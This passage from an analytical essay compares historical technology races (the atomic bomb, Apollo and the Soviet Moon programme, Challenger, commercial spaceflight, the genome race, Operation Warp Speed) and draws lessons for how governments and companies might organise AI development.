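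Senior people in the middle of a war considered the worst case and were apparently prepared to stop. A company that feared losing a market might not have been. But Ord points out that secrecy prevented any outside review, and that the people checking the danger also wanted their country to have the bomb. The reassuring answer came from replacing Teller's cautious assumptions with more realistic ones, a step that an outsider should check. Ord suggests that the project could have asked a second team to repeat the analysis independently, or had a "red team" make the strongest case against going ahead, neither of which would have required telling the public.

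The calculation was correct, but Ord doubts that it was reliable enough for what was at stake. He compares it with the calculation for Castle Bravo, an American bomb test in 1954. Los Alamos scientists assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute no energy. It contributed more than the form they were counting on, and the explosion was three times as large as predicted. This happened even though they had spent much longer on this calculation than on the earlier one and knew more about fusion by then.

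If the danger had been real, stopping the American work would also not have removed it, because a German test could have caused the same disaster. German physicists had a similar worry about fission. Albert Speer, the armaments minister, recalled that Werner Heisenberg would not say for certain that a chain reaction could be controlled.

The project had been less careful earlier in Chicago, where Compton built the first reactor under a sports stand in the crowded city without telling Groves or the committee above him. When Groves found out, he and a group of scientists took several days to satisfy themselves that the danger was small, then let the work go ahead. The project was more cautious with its production plants, and moved the main plutonium works to a remote part of Washington State, partly because the Tennessee site was uncomfortably close to Knoxville.

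### The Soviet bomb

The American monopoly lasted four years. The Soviet Union had cut back its atomic research when Germany invaded in 1941, and restarted it in 1943 with about 20 scientists. Its leaders had learned from spies that the United States, Britain and Germany were working on a bomb. Soviet physicists had guessed as much when the names of prominent American scientists disappeared from the journals.

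The spies then supplied technical details. Soviet scientists had assumed that a reactor needed enriched uranium and had not thought of using plutonium. Information stolen in 1943 corrected both mistakes. The most valuable spy was Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British mission. In 1945 he passed on a detailed description of the implosion bomb. The merger with Britain therefore sped up the American bomb but helped the Soviet Union copy it. Ord reports that espionage is usually estimated to have saved the Soviet Union one to two years.

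Control of uranium was at most a partial obstacle to other countries. By the end of the war the United States and Britain had about 90% of the world's high-grade ore, but lower-grade ore was too common for anyone to control. The Soviet Union also seized uranium in Germany, and the head of its programme thought this brought forward its first plutonium-producing reactor by about a year.

The bombing of Hiroshima probably helped the Soviet Union as much as any stolen document, because it showed that an atomic bomb was possible. Until then, a government risked spending a fortune only to find that it wasn't. The Soviet Union expanded its programme immediately and tested a bomb in August 1949. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr had proposed that the Allies tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, in the hope of avoiding an arms race. Roosevelt was interested, but Winston Churchill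 rejected the idea. Bohr's plan would have given away little, since Soviet spies were already getting the secrets, but nobody can know whether it would have worked.

The next leads were shorter. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb, which gets much of its energy from fusion, in 1952. The Soviet Union tested a partial version in 1953 and a full one in 1955. Intercontinental missiles followed in 1959 and 1960.

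### Competing laboratories and competing missiles

After the Soviet test, Teller and Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist behind the electromagnetic method, argued that Los Alamos was developing the hydrogen bomb too slowly and needed competition. The Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that had taken over from the Army, opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, in September 1952.

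Los Alamos exploded the first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, only weeks after Livermore opened, so competition between the two laboratories didn't produce it. Livermore's first two test devices, in 1953, barely exploded, but it later designed a compact warhead for the Navy's submarine missiles. A second laboratory also gave the government experts who could check the first one's work, which the ignition calculation had lacked. Yet the mistake about lithium went undetected before the Castle Bravo test, when Livermore had existed for eighteen months. The laboratories competed for status and for new weapons to design, but the government was the customer for both and could order either to stop.

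The missile programmes of the 1950s were a less deliberate form of competition. The Air Force was developing a medium-range missile called Thor and the Army one called Jupiter, with almost the same range and nearly the same engine. The government could sensibly have treated them as prototypes and chosen one, but within weeks of the Soviet Union launching Sputnik, the first satellite, in October 1957, the Eisenhower administration ordered both into production. The United States sent Thor to Britain and Jupiter to Italy and Turkey, and had withdrawn both by the end of 1963. Parallel development saves time only if someone is willing to cancel the loser, which was politically difficult because each missile belonged to a different armed service.

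Americans were by then alarmed about a "missile gap", the supposed Soviet lead in long-range missiles. According to *Are you really in a race?*, the Soviet leadership had decided in 1958 against building such missiles in large numbers. For the second time, the United States was hurrying to beat a programme that its rival had chosen not to pursue. The armed services benefited from the larger estimates, which each could use to ask for more missiles.

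### How far the comparison with AI goes

Some of this applies fairly directly to AI. A developer that cannot see its rival's work may hurry for no reason, and showing that something is possible encourages everyone else to try. Ord also draws on the spying to guess that even an AI project as secure as Los Alamos would leak its key ideas within about two months to two years. A project that planned to build a powerful system first and make it safe afterwards might therefore have very little time to make it safe. He concludes that safety research has to proceed alongside the rest of the work.

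But the bomb was an unusually well-defined goal. Groves knew what he had to deliver, and a test would show whether it worked. The clear goal also made it easier to fund several routes at once, because it would be plain whether each one produced bomb material. AGI has no agreed test, so a government would find it harder to tell when its own project, or a rival's, had finished.

The bomb also had no civilian market. *Reflections on "Making the Atomic Bomb"*, a blog essay, calls it "purely a device of death". DuPont could promise to leave the business because there was no other customer. AI companies sell each new model to the public and use the income to help pay for the next. A state monopoly would have to take over that business, close it, or let it continue alongside its own work.

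The last difference is that a thief can steal a finished AI model, but atomic spies could steal only information. Uranium-235 came out of enormous plants a little at a time, and a spy who had the complete design of a bomb still needed a government willing to build such plants. Fuchs's documents saved the Soviet Union time, but the country still took another four years to get a bomb. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, and governments can try to control who buys them. But a thief who copies a model's weights can use the model the same day if he has enough computers to run it.

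## Space: from the Moon race to commercial launch

Unlike the secret Manhattan Project, Apollo, the programme that landed Americans on the Moon, had a public goal and deadline. In April 1961, just after the Soviet Union had sent the first man into orbit, President John F. Kennedy asked for a space programme "which promises dramatic results in which we could win" (quoted in The Planetary Society, *How much did the Apollo program cost?*). His advisers favoured a Moon landing partly because neither country had a big enough rocket, so the Soviet lead in existing rockets would count for less. On 25 May Kennedy asked Congress to commit the country to landing a man on the Moon before the end of the decade. The United States had sent its first astronaut into space only twenty days earlier and had not yet put anyone into orbit (Gebhardt, 2017, *50 years on, reminders of Apollo 1 beckon a safer future*).

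### Who built Apollo

The annual budget of NASA, the civilian space agency, rose from $500 million in 1960 to $5.2 billion in 1965, or 5.3% of federal spending, according to American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*. At its peak, Apollo cost roughly 0.4% of GDP a year. James Webb, who ran the agency, expected the enthusiasm to fade, so he stretched his estimates as far as he could to let NASA finish even if Congress gave it less than he asked for. NASA's budget did begin to fall in the mid-1960s, years before the first landing. Apollo cost $25.8 billion in total, according to The Planetary Society's *Project Apollo Program Obligations* (2022).

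Between 80% and 90% of NASA's budget in the 1960s went to outside suppliers. The contractor workforce grew from 36,500 in 1960 to 376,700 in 1965, while NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 to 36,000. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built one stage of the Saturn V, the Moon rocket, and American Spacecraft's *The Program Management Concept* counts more than 250 subcontractors working for the main suppliers. Webb used the contracts to build political support. A NASA official gave congressmen a practical reason for using contractors as well, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*. Apollo employment had risen to 300,000 and then fallen to 153,000 within 18 months, and hiring and dismissing government employees at that rate would have disrupted the civil service.

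So private companies did most of the work on what was still a government-led programme. NASA chose the design, set the dates and paid the costs, usually on cost-plus terms. It also decided how much testing to do. In October 1963 George Mueller, its head of human spaceflight, thought cautious testing was delaying the programme and ordered all three stages of the Saturn V to fly together from the first launch instead of one at a time. Some of his staff objected, according to Invention & Technology's *Fire In The Cockpit!*. The first Saturn V flew successfully in November 1967, so this particular shortcut worked.

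### The fire on the launch pad

On 27 January 1967 three astronauts, Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee, were rehearsing a countdown in an Apollo capsule on top of an unfuelled rocket when a fire broke out, probably from an electrical arc. The cabin held pure oxygen at slightly above atmospheric pressure and a lot of flammable material, and the hatch took at least 90 seconds to open. The fire used up the oxygen in less than half a minute, and all three men died from inhaling toxic gases.

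The official findings don't list the deadline as a cause, although several describe hurried work. According to the Apollo 204 Review Board's *Findings, Determinations And Recommendations*, NASA accepted the capsule with 113 significant engineering changes still undone, and another 623 followed. Staff received 209 pages of revised test procedure at 5.30 the evening before the test and four more pages that morning. Nobody completed or signed the list of problems that had to be settled before the test. The board, whose members came mostly from NASA, judged that the late revisions had not contributed to the accident. American Spacecraft's *The Fire That Seared the Spaceport* describes test teams working round the clock from the capsule's arrival in August, stopping only for Christmas and New Year's Day.

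The Senate Committee on Aeronautical and Space Sciences' *Apollo 204 Accident* (1968) instead blames overconfidence, and several of the circumstances behind the accident could have arisen without a deadline. Earlier American capsules had used pure oxygen without trouble, and nobody classified the test as hazardous. Yet in 1964 a scientist at North American, which built the capsule, had published a warning that pure oxygen was an especially great fire hazard on the launch pad. Engineers had also deliberately chosen a slow hatch because they feared that a quick-opening one might open by accident in space.

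The most direct evidence that the schedule contributed to the fire came from Webb. He told the committee in November 1967 that the redesigned capsule used some knowledge that NASA already had at the time of the fire "but which we could not incorporate without major change in the whole schedule". His example was removing combustible material, which the committee considered the most important improvement. Gene Kranz, a flight director, told his controllers after the fire that they had been "too gung-ho about the schedule", words he repeated in *NASA Exploration Plans* (Kranz, 2019). Apollo Explorer's *Chariots for Apollo* argues that meeting schedules was "not the whole story". That seems right, but Webb's admission makes it hard to argue that the schedule played no part.

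NASA then stopped flying astronauts for twenty months. It replaced the hatch, removed most of the flammable material and set up a safety office independent of the flight programme. The delay gave other late parts of Apollo, including the lunar lander, time to catch up. In May 1967 NASA put the extra cost at $472 million, about 2% of the total. The Senate committee put safety first but still wanted to keep the target date, arguing that without one the programme would need ever more time and money. Two of its members, Edward Brooke and Charles Percy, added that a landing after 1970 would not be a disaster and that the country would accept a delay.

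Brooke and Percy also saw a weakness in NASA's procurement. More than a year before the fire, Apollo's director had written a harsh review of North American's work, and Webb at first denied to Congress that it existed. The senators suspected that the company had performed badly partly because it thought NASA had no other contractor to turn to, and competition with the Soviet Union did not change that. Still, senators could question Webb in public and print their doubts, which nobody could have done with Groves.

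### Three chief designers and one Moon

The Soviet government owned every organisation in its Moon programme but could not make them work together. State design bureaus developed the missiles and spacecraft, and each answered to a powerful chief designer. Sergei Korolev's bureau had launched the first satellite and the first man into space. Vladimir Chelomei, a missile designer who employed Khrushchev's son, wanted the Moon programme for his own bureau. Valentin Glushko made the best large rocket engines in the country and had been quarrelling with Korolev for years.

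The Soviet government did not approve a Moon landing until August 1964, more than three years after Kennedy's speech. Until then, the United States was racing to land before a rival that had no approved plan to do so, although the Soviets did lead in other kinds of space flight. The 1964 decision gave the landing to Korolev and a separate flight around the Moon to Chelomei. The government changed the arrangement again the following year.

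Korolev and Glushko could not agree on fuel. Glushko preferred propellants that are easy to store and ignite on contact with each other but are extremely poisonous. Korolev refused to launch cosmonauts with them and wanted liquid oxygen and kerosene. Glushko would not build him the engines, and offered his own to Chelomei for a competing Moon rocket. Korolev had to turn to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau made aircraft engines and could supply only fairly small rocket engines. The first stage of Korolev's rocket, the N1, therefore needed thirty engines, while the Saturn V's first stage had five.

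To save money and time, the programme never built a stand to test-fire the complete first stage, so all thirty engines first ran together at launch. Engineers could not fire the early engines twice, so they tested a few from each batch and installed others that had never run. The N1 flew four times between February 1969 and November 1972, and failed each time before the first stage had finished firing. In July 1969, less than three weeks before Apollo 11 landed, one fell back onto its launch pad and destroyed it. Korolev had died in 1966. Glushko took over the merged bureau in 1974 and cancelled the N1 when improved rockets were almost ready to fly.

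NASA's centres were rivals too, and they argued for more than a year about how to reach the Moon, but in 1962 headquarters picked one method and everybody then worked on it. The Soviet Union had no equivalent of NASA headquarters, and each designer could appeal to his own patrons in the party, the ministries and the armed forces. The Soviet Union also spent much less on the Moon than the United States did, so a united effort might have lost as well. Splitting a limited budget was especially harmful because the landing depended on a single enormous rocket. This resembles the case in the patent-race illustration where no separate team can afford the one purchase that matters. A national AI project could be just as divided if its laboratories kept separate staff, computing power and allies in government.

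Secrecy between the two countries also hid useful warnings. In March 1961 a trainee cosmonaut, Valentin Bondarenko, burned to death in an oxygen-rich pressure chamber, and the Soviet Union concealed his death for 25 years. NASA had ignored oxygen fires in the United States, so it might have ignored this one too. Three months after the Apollo fire, the Soviet Union put Vladimir Komarov aboard the first crewed Soyuz, although the uncrewed test flights had all gone badly. He died when his parachute lines tangled during the descent.

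### Challenger: a deadline without a close rival

NASA landed on the Moon six times, the last time in 1972, and then turned to the space shuttle, a partly reusable spaceplane. It had won political support for the shuttle by promising frequent, cheap flights. In the mid-1980s nobody else had anything like it, and the Soviet version first flew in 1988, without a crew. Europe's Ariane rocket competed to launch commercial satellites, but the main pressure on NASA came from its own promises. NASA flew nine shuttle missions in 1985, planned 15 for 1986 and was aiming for 24 a year.

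On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, advised NASA not to launch *Challenger* the next morning. Cold stiffened the rubber seals in the booster joints, and the forecast was far below 12°C, the lowest seal temperature on any earlier flight. NASA managers objected, and one asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. A seal failed, the shuttle broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

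The presidential commission that investigated the Challenger disaster concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position to accommodate a major customer. It also criticised the strain that the flight schedule had put on NASA. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later disputed that managers had knowingly risked lives. In her account, they had seen damaged seals on earlier flights that ended safely, and had gradually come to treat the damage as normal. These explanations fit together fairly well, because a crowded schedule makes it harder to stop for every oddity. Ending a race would not have removed this pressure, which came from a state monopoly's own target and its supplier's dependence on that one customer.

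### Buying deliveries instead of rockets

A second shuttle, *Columbia*, broke up in 2003. President George W. Bush decided to retire the fleet once it had finished building the International Space Station, so NASA needed another way to deliver supplies. In 2006 it started the Commercial Orbital Transportation Services (COTS) programme. NASA paid companies pre-agreed sums for reaching milestones, and the companies had to find the rest of the money. Zapata explains in *An Assessment of Cost Improvements in the NASA COTS/CRS Program* that the companies kept the rockets and spacecraft, and NASA later bought deliveries from them.

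SpaceX received $396 million from NASA and put in $454 million of its own. Rocketplane Kistler could not raise its share, so NASA dropped it and chose Orbital Sciences instead. In May 2012 SpaceX's Dragon became the first commercial spacecraft to reach the station. Zapata calculates that cargo up to mid-2017 cost NASA about $89,000 a kilogram with SpaceX and $135,000 with Orbital, compared with $272,000 on the shuttle. His figures include the failed flights, for which NASA paid and received nothing. Orbital lost one of these flights in October 2014, when its rocket exploded. The rocket used engines that Kuznetsov's bureau had built for the N1 some forty years earlier.

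The most famous evidence for buying this way concerns SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket. NASA used its standard cost model to estimate what the rocket would have cost under different approaches. Most of these figures come from NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011), and the actual cost is from a NASA statement quoted by Zapata.

| Development of Falcon 9 | Cost in millions of dollars |
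|---|---|
| First estimate, traditional NASA approach | 3,977 |
| First estimate, more commercial approach | 1,695 |
| Revised estimate, cost-plus contract | 1,383 |
| Revised estimate, fixed-price contract | 443 |
| Actual cost, including 90 for the smaller Falcon 1 | 390 |

The revised cost-plus estimate was about three and a half times the actual cost, which is a very large difference. The popular claim that SpaceX did the job for a tenth of the price comes from comparing the top and bottom rows, but the top figure is a poor one to use. NASA staff later visited SpaceX's factory and found that the model behind it had missed, among other things, how much the company was reusing from Falcon 1.

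The two revised estimates are also weaker evidence about the effect of contract type than they appear to be. The cost-plus figure includes a contractor fee, programme support and a reserve for problems, totalling $483 million. The fixed-price figure excludes all three, which accounts for just over half of the gap. Much of the rest comes from the analysts' assumptions about a fixed-price project, including stable requirements, lean management and an efficient team with no government oversight. Analysts can use the model to estimate what those advantages would be worth, but not to show that a fixed price produces them.

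NASA never analysed in detail why the actual cost was so low. SpaceX credited its small workforce, its modest facilities and doing most of the work itself, since it estimated that each dollar of work cost three to five dollars when subcontracted. SpaceX also said, in an account published by SpaceNews, that the rocket went from a blank sheet to its first launch in four years and seven months.

### Boeing under both kinds of contract

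NASA next bought transport for astronauts. In September 2014 it awarded fixed-price contracts worth up to $4.2 billion to Boeing and up to $2.6 billion to SpaceX, and hoped to start flights in 2017. SpaceX first carried astronauts in May 2020, a year after one of its capsules exploded in a ground test. Boeing's capsule, Starliner, failed to reach the station on its first uncrewed flight in 2019 and carried nobody until June 2024. Several thrusters failed on that flight, and NASA brought Starliner back empty. The two astronauts waited until March 2025 to come home with SpaceX. In November 2025 NASA cut Boeing's order from six flights to four and made the next one a cargo flight.

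Paying two companies, which had looked wasteful, let NASA be careful when Starliner ran into trouble, because it had another capsule. It had no such alternative for Apollo in 1967 or the shuttle in 1986. The arrangement also partly protected taxpayers, since Boeing absorbed losses of around $2 billion. But in 2019 NASA's inspector general reported that the agency had agreed to pay Boeing $287 million above its fixed prices to avoid a gap in flights, which it might have prevented for less.

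Boeing is also a main contractor for the Space Launch System (SLS), a very large rocket that Congress in 2010 ordered NASA to build. Congress wanted it to reuse shuttle technology and existing contracts where practicable, and to be ready by the end of 2016. NASA mostly used cost-plus contracts. *Auditors to NASA* (Clark, 2011) reported that a review by the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton (2011) had found the early estimates too optimistic. The SLS first flew in November 2022, almost six years late, after NASA had spent about $24 billion on it. The inspector general put the cost of each of the first four launches at $4.1 billion, including the crew capsule and ground systems.

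The same company ran years late under both kinds of contract. This is only one company, but it suggests that a fixed price is more likely to change who loses money than whether the work is on time.

### What else made commercial launch cheaper

Falcon 9 was a medium-sized rocket for ordinary orbits, whereas the SLS had to send astronauts towards the Moon using parts that Congress had largely chosen in advance. Some of the difference in cost would therefore have remained under any type of contract.

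SpaceX could also draw on decades of public research. NASA had paid for much of the basic work on engines, and SpaceX developed Dragon's heat shield from a material NASA scientists had invented. A company with only the knowledge available in 1961 could not have built Falcon 9 for $390 million.

NASA was an unusually helpful customer, too. In December 2008, when SpaceX was close to running out of money, it received a $1.6 billion contract for cargo deliveries. According to GAO, the congressional audit office, NASA also planned to use the rockets from the cargo programme to launch medium-sized science missions. A company with a large guaranteed buyer can raise private money more easily. The leading AI companies already have many other customers, so a government contract would help them less. NASA could also specify that it wanted 20 tonnes of cargo from each company at a known orbit, and check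 that it had arrived. It would be much harder to specify what a general-purpose AI model should do and check that it does it.

COTS looks especially good because SpaceX did so well. The same method would look much more ordinary if Kistler or Boeing were the main example.

### Back to the Moon

Artemis, the current American Moon programme, combines both ways of buying. The government's SLS rocket and Orion capsule carry the crew, while SpaceX and Blue Origin are building competing landers under fixed-price contracts. In 2019 the White House moved the target date for the first landing from 2028 to 2024. It is now back at 2028, partly because of funding. The Planetary Society's *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* puts Apollo's cost up to its first landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars, and projects roughly $105 billion for Artemis.

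In February 2026 Jared Isaacman, NASA's new head, changed Artemis III from a landing to a test in Earth orbit, where Orion will practise docking with vehicles from SpaceX and Blue Origin. Dinner (2026), in *When will SpaceX and Blue Origin fly to the moon?*, dates the test to the third quarter of 2027. Artemis IV would then make the landing. NASA intends to wait as long as possible before choosing a lander for it, according to CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*. Waiting makes sense in case one company runs into serious trouble, as Blue Origin did in May 2026, when one of its rockets exploded in a ground test and destroyed its Florida launch site. SpaceX's Starship has only recently completed its first orbital flight, and Creech, in *NASA's Human Landing System*, still lists a test of transferring fuel between ships among its milestones. As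 of October 2026, neither lander had carried people or docked with a crewed spacecraft.

CBS News describes NASA as in a self-declared race with China. At an October press conference, Isaacman rejected the idea that "more time, more money, and flying less" would make the work safer, according to KSL's *'The most complicated launch campaign ever'*. He has a point about flying less, since teams that seldom launch lose practice. But the long pause after the Apollo fire produced a much safer capsule. So far NASA has added a test flight instead of removing one, and it still requires each company to complete an uncrewed demonstration before astronauts use its lander.

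China plans to land two astronauts on the Moon before 2030, a target it has kept since 2023. *China Unveils Their Plan for a Crewed Moon Landing* (Williams, 2026) describes a single state programme with one design, which uses separate rockets for the lander and the crew. A smaller related rocket first flew in July 2026, according to *China aims for manned moon landing before 2030* in the state newspaper Global Times. The lander has passed a landing and take-off test but has not yet made its uncrewed flight. Chinese organisations have until March 2027 to propose experiments for that flight, according to City News Service's *China plans 2-astronaut lunar landing before 2030*. *China Presses Forward on Human Moon Landing Before 2030* (David, 2026) quotes the programme's deputy chief designer, Wang Xiang, telling Chinese television that it tries to fly every crewed mission without people first.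 Chinese officials have not publicly moved their date forward in response to the American one. If China meets its target, NASA can slip by another year or so and still land first.

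## The human genome and Covid vaccines: public money and private rivals

In the Moon race, two governments competed, and American companies were suppliers. The race to sequence the human genome was a rarer case, between a public programme and a private company. In Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid vaccines, the government backed several rival companies at once, and a separate public agency decided whether their vaccines were good enough to use.

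### Two ways to read a genome

The human genome is a sequence of about three billion chemical letters. The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a planned budget of $3 billion and aimed to read nearly all of the sequence by 2005. The US National Institutes of Health and Department of Energy led the project, and twenty centres in six countries did most of the sequencing.

No machine could read a whole chromosome from end to end, so scientists read short pieces and joined them where they overlapped. *Beyond the Human Genome Project* compares this to doing a jigsaw. Scientists on the public project first cut the DNA into fragments of about 150,000 letters and copied them inside bacteria. They worked out where each fragment belonged before reading it, so a mistake in one fragment did not spoil the rest. This method was reliable but very slow, according to *Challenges, Solutions, and Quality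 Metrics of Personal Genome Assembly*.

The faster alternative, whole-genome shotgun sequencing, skips the map. Scientists break up the genome at random, read the pieces and use a computer to order them. Human DNA is full of repeats, so many pieces look alike and the computer can easily put them in the wrong place. *Life Will Never Be the Same* (Strivens, 2000) reported that geneticists were still debating in May 2000 whether the method suited a genome as large as the human one.

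The public project gave its results away as it went along. In 1995 two of its leading scientists, John Sulston and Robert Waterston, promised to post new stretches of sequence as soon as they had checked them. *The Bermuda Triangle* describes how they had already done this in their work on a worm. The following year the heads of the largest laboratories met in Bermuda and agreed to put new data online within 24 hours, where anyone, including a competitor, could use it at once. American policy had previously allowed six months.

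### How Celera changed the schedule

The public project gained a private competitor in May 1998, when Craig Venter, a geneticist who had already sequenced a bacterium with the shotgun method, announced that a new company, Celera, would sequence the human genome within three years. Celera's parent company made sequencing machines and sold them to the public laboratories, so it earned money from both sides of the race.

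Celera planned to sell access to its database and to release data publicly every three months. When public scientists objected, Venter replied that a company did not have to release anything, and that "quarterly is a lot closer to nightly than it is to never". *The human genome as the common heritage of humanity* quotes this exchange and describes the public side's fear that private enterprise would control the genome. The public project's leaders asked for more money and concentrated the work in five large centres. They moved the completion date from 2005 to 2003 and promised a rough draft sooner. By May 2000 they had 85% of the genome in draft.

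The Human Genome Project finished in April 2003, two years earlier than first planned, probably only partly because of competition from Celera. Many observers at the time credited Celera with the project's new schedule, and the timing supports them. But faster sequencing machines came on the market at about the same time, and the public laboratories would presumably have bought them anyway.

The public draft of the human genome cost something like $300 million worldwide, about as much as Celera spent. The public project's total was about $2.7 billion, nine times Celera's, but the totals are not a fair comparison of efficiency because the public figure covers thirteen years of mapping, developing methods, sequencing other organisms and correcting errors.

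Celera also used the public draft. The company read each letter of the genome about five times on average, then added enough public data to bring the total to about eight, so roughly a third of its data came from its rival. *Genomic Approaches to the Genetics of Alcoholism* likewise describes Celera's genome as a combination of Celera's own data and the public project's. The public scientists could not use Celera's unpublished data in return. Some of them later argued that Celera had never shown that its method worked without their help, which Celera's scientists denied.

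### A negotiated tie

Talks about combining the two efforts broke down in early 2000, mainly over how long Celera could control the combined data. In March, President Bill Clinton and British Prime Minister Tony Blair called for raw genome data to be freely available, and biotechnology shares fell sharply. Aristides Patrinos, who ran the Energy Department's part of the project, then invited Venter and Francis Collins, the project's overall head, to his home, and the two agreed to announce their drafts together.

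Clinton and Blair made the joint announcement on 26 June 2000, although neither the public project nor Celera had a complete draft. Both teams could claim success without proving that they had come first. They published separate papers in February 2001, and Celera then stopped sequencing.

The public project spent two more years filling gaps and correcting errors. Its 2003 version covered about 99% of the part of the genome it had set out to read. Other scientists published the first complete sequence, including the most repetitive parts, in 2022. The race therefore produced two rough drafts quickly, and the public project did the slower work of improving one after Celera had left. Celera had no commercial reason to do that work, because its customers would soon be able to get the public version for free.

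### What Celera's ownership cost later research

Celera kept some control over its data after 2001. Academics could use the data free for non-commercial research, but a company needed a licence to develop a product with it. Drug companies reportedly paid $5–15 million a year for the database, and universities and other non-profit organisations paid $7,500–15,000 per laboratory. They paid even though it was public knowledge that the Human Genome Project would release the same genes by 2003.

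The economist Heidi Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, measured how this control affected later work. Of 27,882 known genes, 1,682 were available only from Celera for a time. She compared these with genes that the public project sequenced in 2001, the year of Celera's draft. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a trait or disease, and 2.1 for each gene in the public group. About 3% of the Celera genes had led to a diagnostic test, versus 5.4% of the public group.

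Some of this gap arose because the public project had first targeted genes of known medical value, such as the one behind Huntington's disease, probably leaving Celera with genes that were less interesting to begin with. When Williams allowed for how much scientists had written about each gene before 2001, the gap shrank to between 20% and 30%.

She checked this result by following the same genes over time, and found that publications increased once a gene left Celera's control. She also compared the 1,047 Celera genes that the public project sequenced in 2002 with the 635 that it sequenced in 2003, two groups that had previously attracted about equal scientific interest. The groups soon had similar numbers of papers each year, but knowledge about the genes released in 2003 remained behind for years. Her results are consistent with a permanent loss of one year of research for each extra year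 of control. This last comparison is the most convincing because it excludes the genes that the public project prioritised.

Williams points out that her study cannot show whether Celera's entry was good overall. She compares what happened with a case where Celera sequenced the same genes and somebody made them free immediately, for example because a government had bought out its rights. Without Celera, those genes might not have been available to anyone before 2002 or 2003. Some scientists who avoided a Celera gene may also have studied a different one, in which case research as a whole lost less than the comparison suggests.

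A rough calculation suggests that the race helped research on balance. Celera controlled 1,047 genes for about a year and 635 for about two, a total of some 2,300 gene-years. Sequencing all 27,882 genes just one month sooner would have gained about as many gene-years, and the race very probably saved more than a month. This calculation treats every gene as equally valuable.

That conclusion depends on the public project having stayed in the race. If it had given up in 1998, Celera could have kept its control much longer, and perhaps nobody would have paid to finish the sequence. A public AI laboratory that published its models might limit private control in the same way, but only if it could afford to keep up. The public genome project could afford to, partly because the draft cost only a few hundred million dollars.

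### Six vaccines for one disease

The Departments of Defense and Health and Human Services announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020. The goal was 300 million doses of safe and effective Covid vaccine, with the first available by January 2021. Officials chose candidates that had promising early data, could enter large trials between July and November, and could yield more than 100 million doses by mid-2021, according to GAO's *Operation Warp Speed* (2021).

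They backed six vaccines, two of each of three types. All six trained the immune system to recognise the spike protein on the surface of the virus, but each type did so differently. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry instructions that make the body's cells produce the protein. Viral-vector vaccines use a harmless virus to carry the instructions. Protein vaccines contain the protein itself, and were the only type of the three that GAO classed as already proven in licensed vaccines.

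The table gives each company's first large production award, for 100 million doses, from GAO's *COVID-19* (2021).

| Company | Type | Award | Progress by late March 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer and BioNTech | mRNA | $1.95 billion | Authorised on 11 December 2020 |
| Moderna | mRNA | $1.2 billion | Authorised on 18 December 2020 |
| Janssen | Viral vector | $1 billion | Authorised on 27 February 2021 |
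| AstraZeneca | Viral vector | $1.2 billion | First results from large trials |
| Novavax | Protein | $1.6 billion | Large trial results from Britain only |
| Sanofi and GSK | Protein | $1.8 billion | Still in a medium-sized trial |

The two fastest vaccines were of a type that nobody had licensed before. Novavax did not receive American authorisation until July 2022, and AstraZeneca and Sanofi never did. An official who had backed only the proven technology would have made a sensible choice but waited an extra year and a half for a vaccine. This illustrates Nelson's argument for parallel projects.

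The table doesn't show that two of the six projects, Janssen's and AstraZeneca's, used the same contractor, Emergent BioSolutions, to make the bulk material for their vaccines. In early 2021 Emergent contaminated a batch of Janssen's vaccine with material from AstraZeneca's and ruined about 15 million doses. Several AI companies could similarly appear independent while depending on one chipmaker or cloud provider.

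Companies normally finish one stage of testing before paying for the next, partly because later stages are expensive and most of the money is lost if the vaccine fails. Under Warp Speed, they ran stages at the same time and began large-scale manufacturing during the trials. One company told GAO that it spent three weeks reviewing its medium-sized trial, instead of the six months it might normally have taken. Another skipped the search for the smallest dose that would work. At least half of the companies started human trials before finishing certain animal studies and relied on data from similar vaccines in the meantime.

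The government chose to start production before the trial results were in, at the risk of having to throw away millions of doses if a vaccine failed. It also used the Defense Production Act to give all six companies priority for scarce supplies.

By mid-March 2021 the government had committed at least $20 billion. It still missed its production target, with companies releasing only 63.7 million doses by the end of January. More money could not immediately end the factories' shortages of trained staff and materials. One factory waited up to twelve weeks for materials that used to arrive within a week.

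### How Moderna's funding differed from Pfizer's

Moderna was a small company that had never brought a product to market. The government gave it $430 million for development in April 2020, before Warp Speed formally existed. In August the government ordered 100 million doses at $12.25 each and paid as Moderna reached agreed milestones, without waiting for authorisation. Moderna would earn another $3 a dose if regulators authorised the vaccine by 31 January 2021, which they did.

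Pfizer, which was much larger, took no American money for development. The government agreed in July to buy 100 million doses at $19.50 each, but only after authorisation and delivery. This resembled NASA's fixed-price purchases of cargo flights. (Pfizer's German partner, BioNTech, did receive development money from the German government.)

Moderna's April award and its first 100 million doses, including the bonus, came to about $1.96 billion, almost exactly what Pfizer received for the same number of doses. The government later added to Moderna's development funding, which made its vaccine somewhat more expensive. The larger difference was that if both vaccines had failed, the government would have lost hundreds of millions of dollars on Moderna and owed Pfizer nothing.

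The government also got more access to companies that took its development money. Moderna and the four other funded companies let officials into their factories and agreed that, if they abandoned a vaccine, they would license the recipe so that another manufacturer could make it for the government. Pfizer refused both terms. Officials still could not use the licensing clause merely because a company was slow or raised its price.

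Regulators authorised the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines a week apart, so there is little reason to think either kind of contract was faster. The two cases suggest that a promise to buy is enough for a rich company, while a small one may need money during development. Leading AI companies can raise very large sums privately, so they are closer to Pfizer's position than to Moderna's.

### Why the race did not lower the standard

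None of these companies could sell a vaccine in the United States without permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In June 2020 the agency told them that a vaccine would have to reduce cases of disease by at least half in a large trial. In October it asked for a median of two months' follow-up after the last dose.

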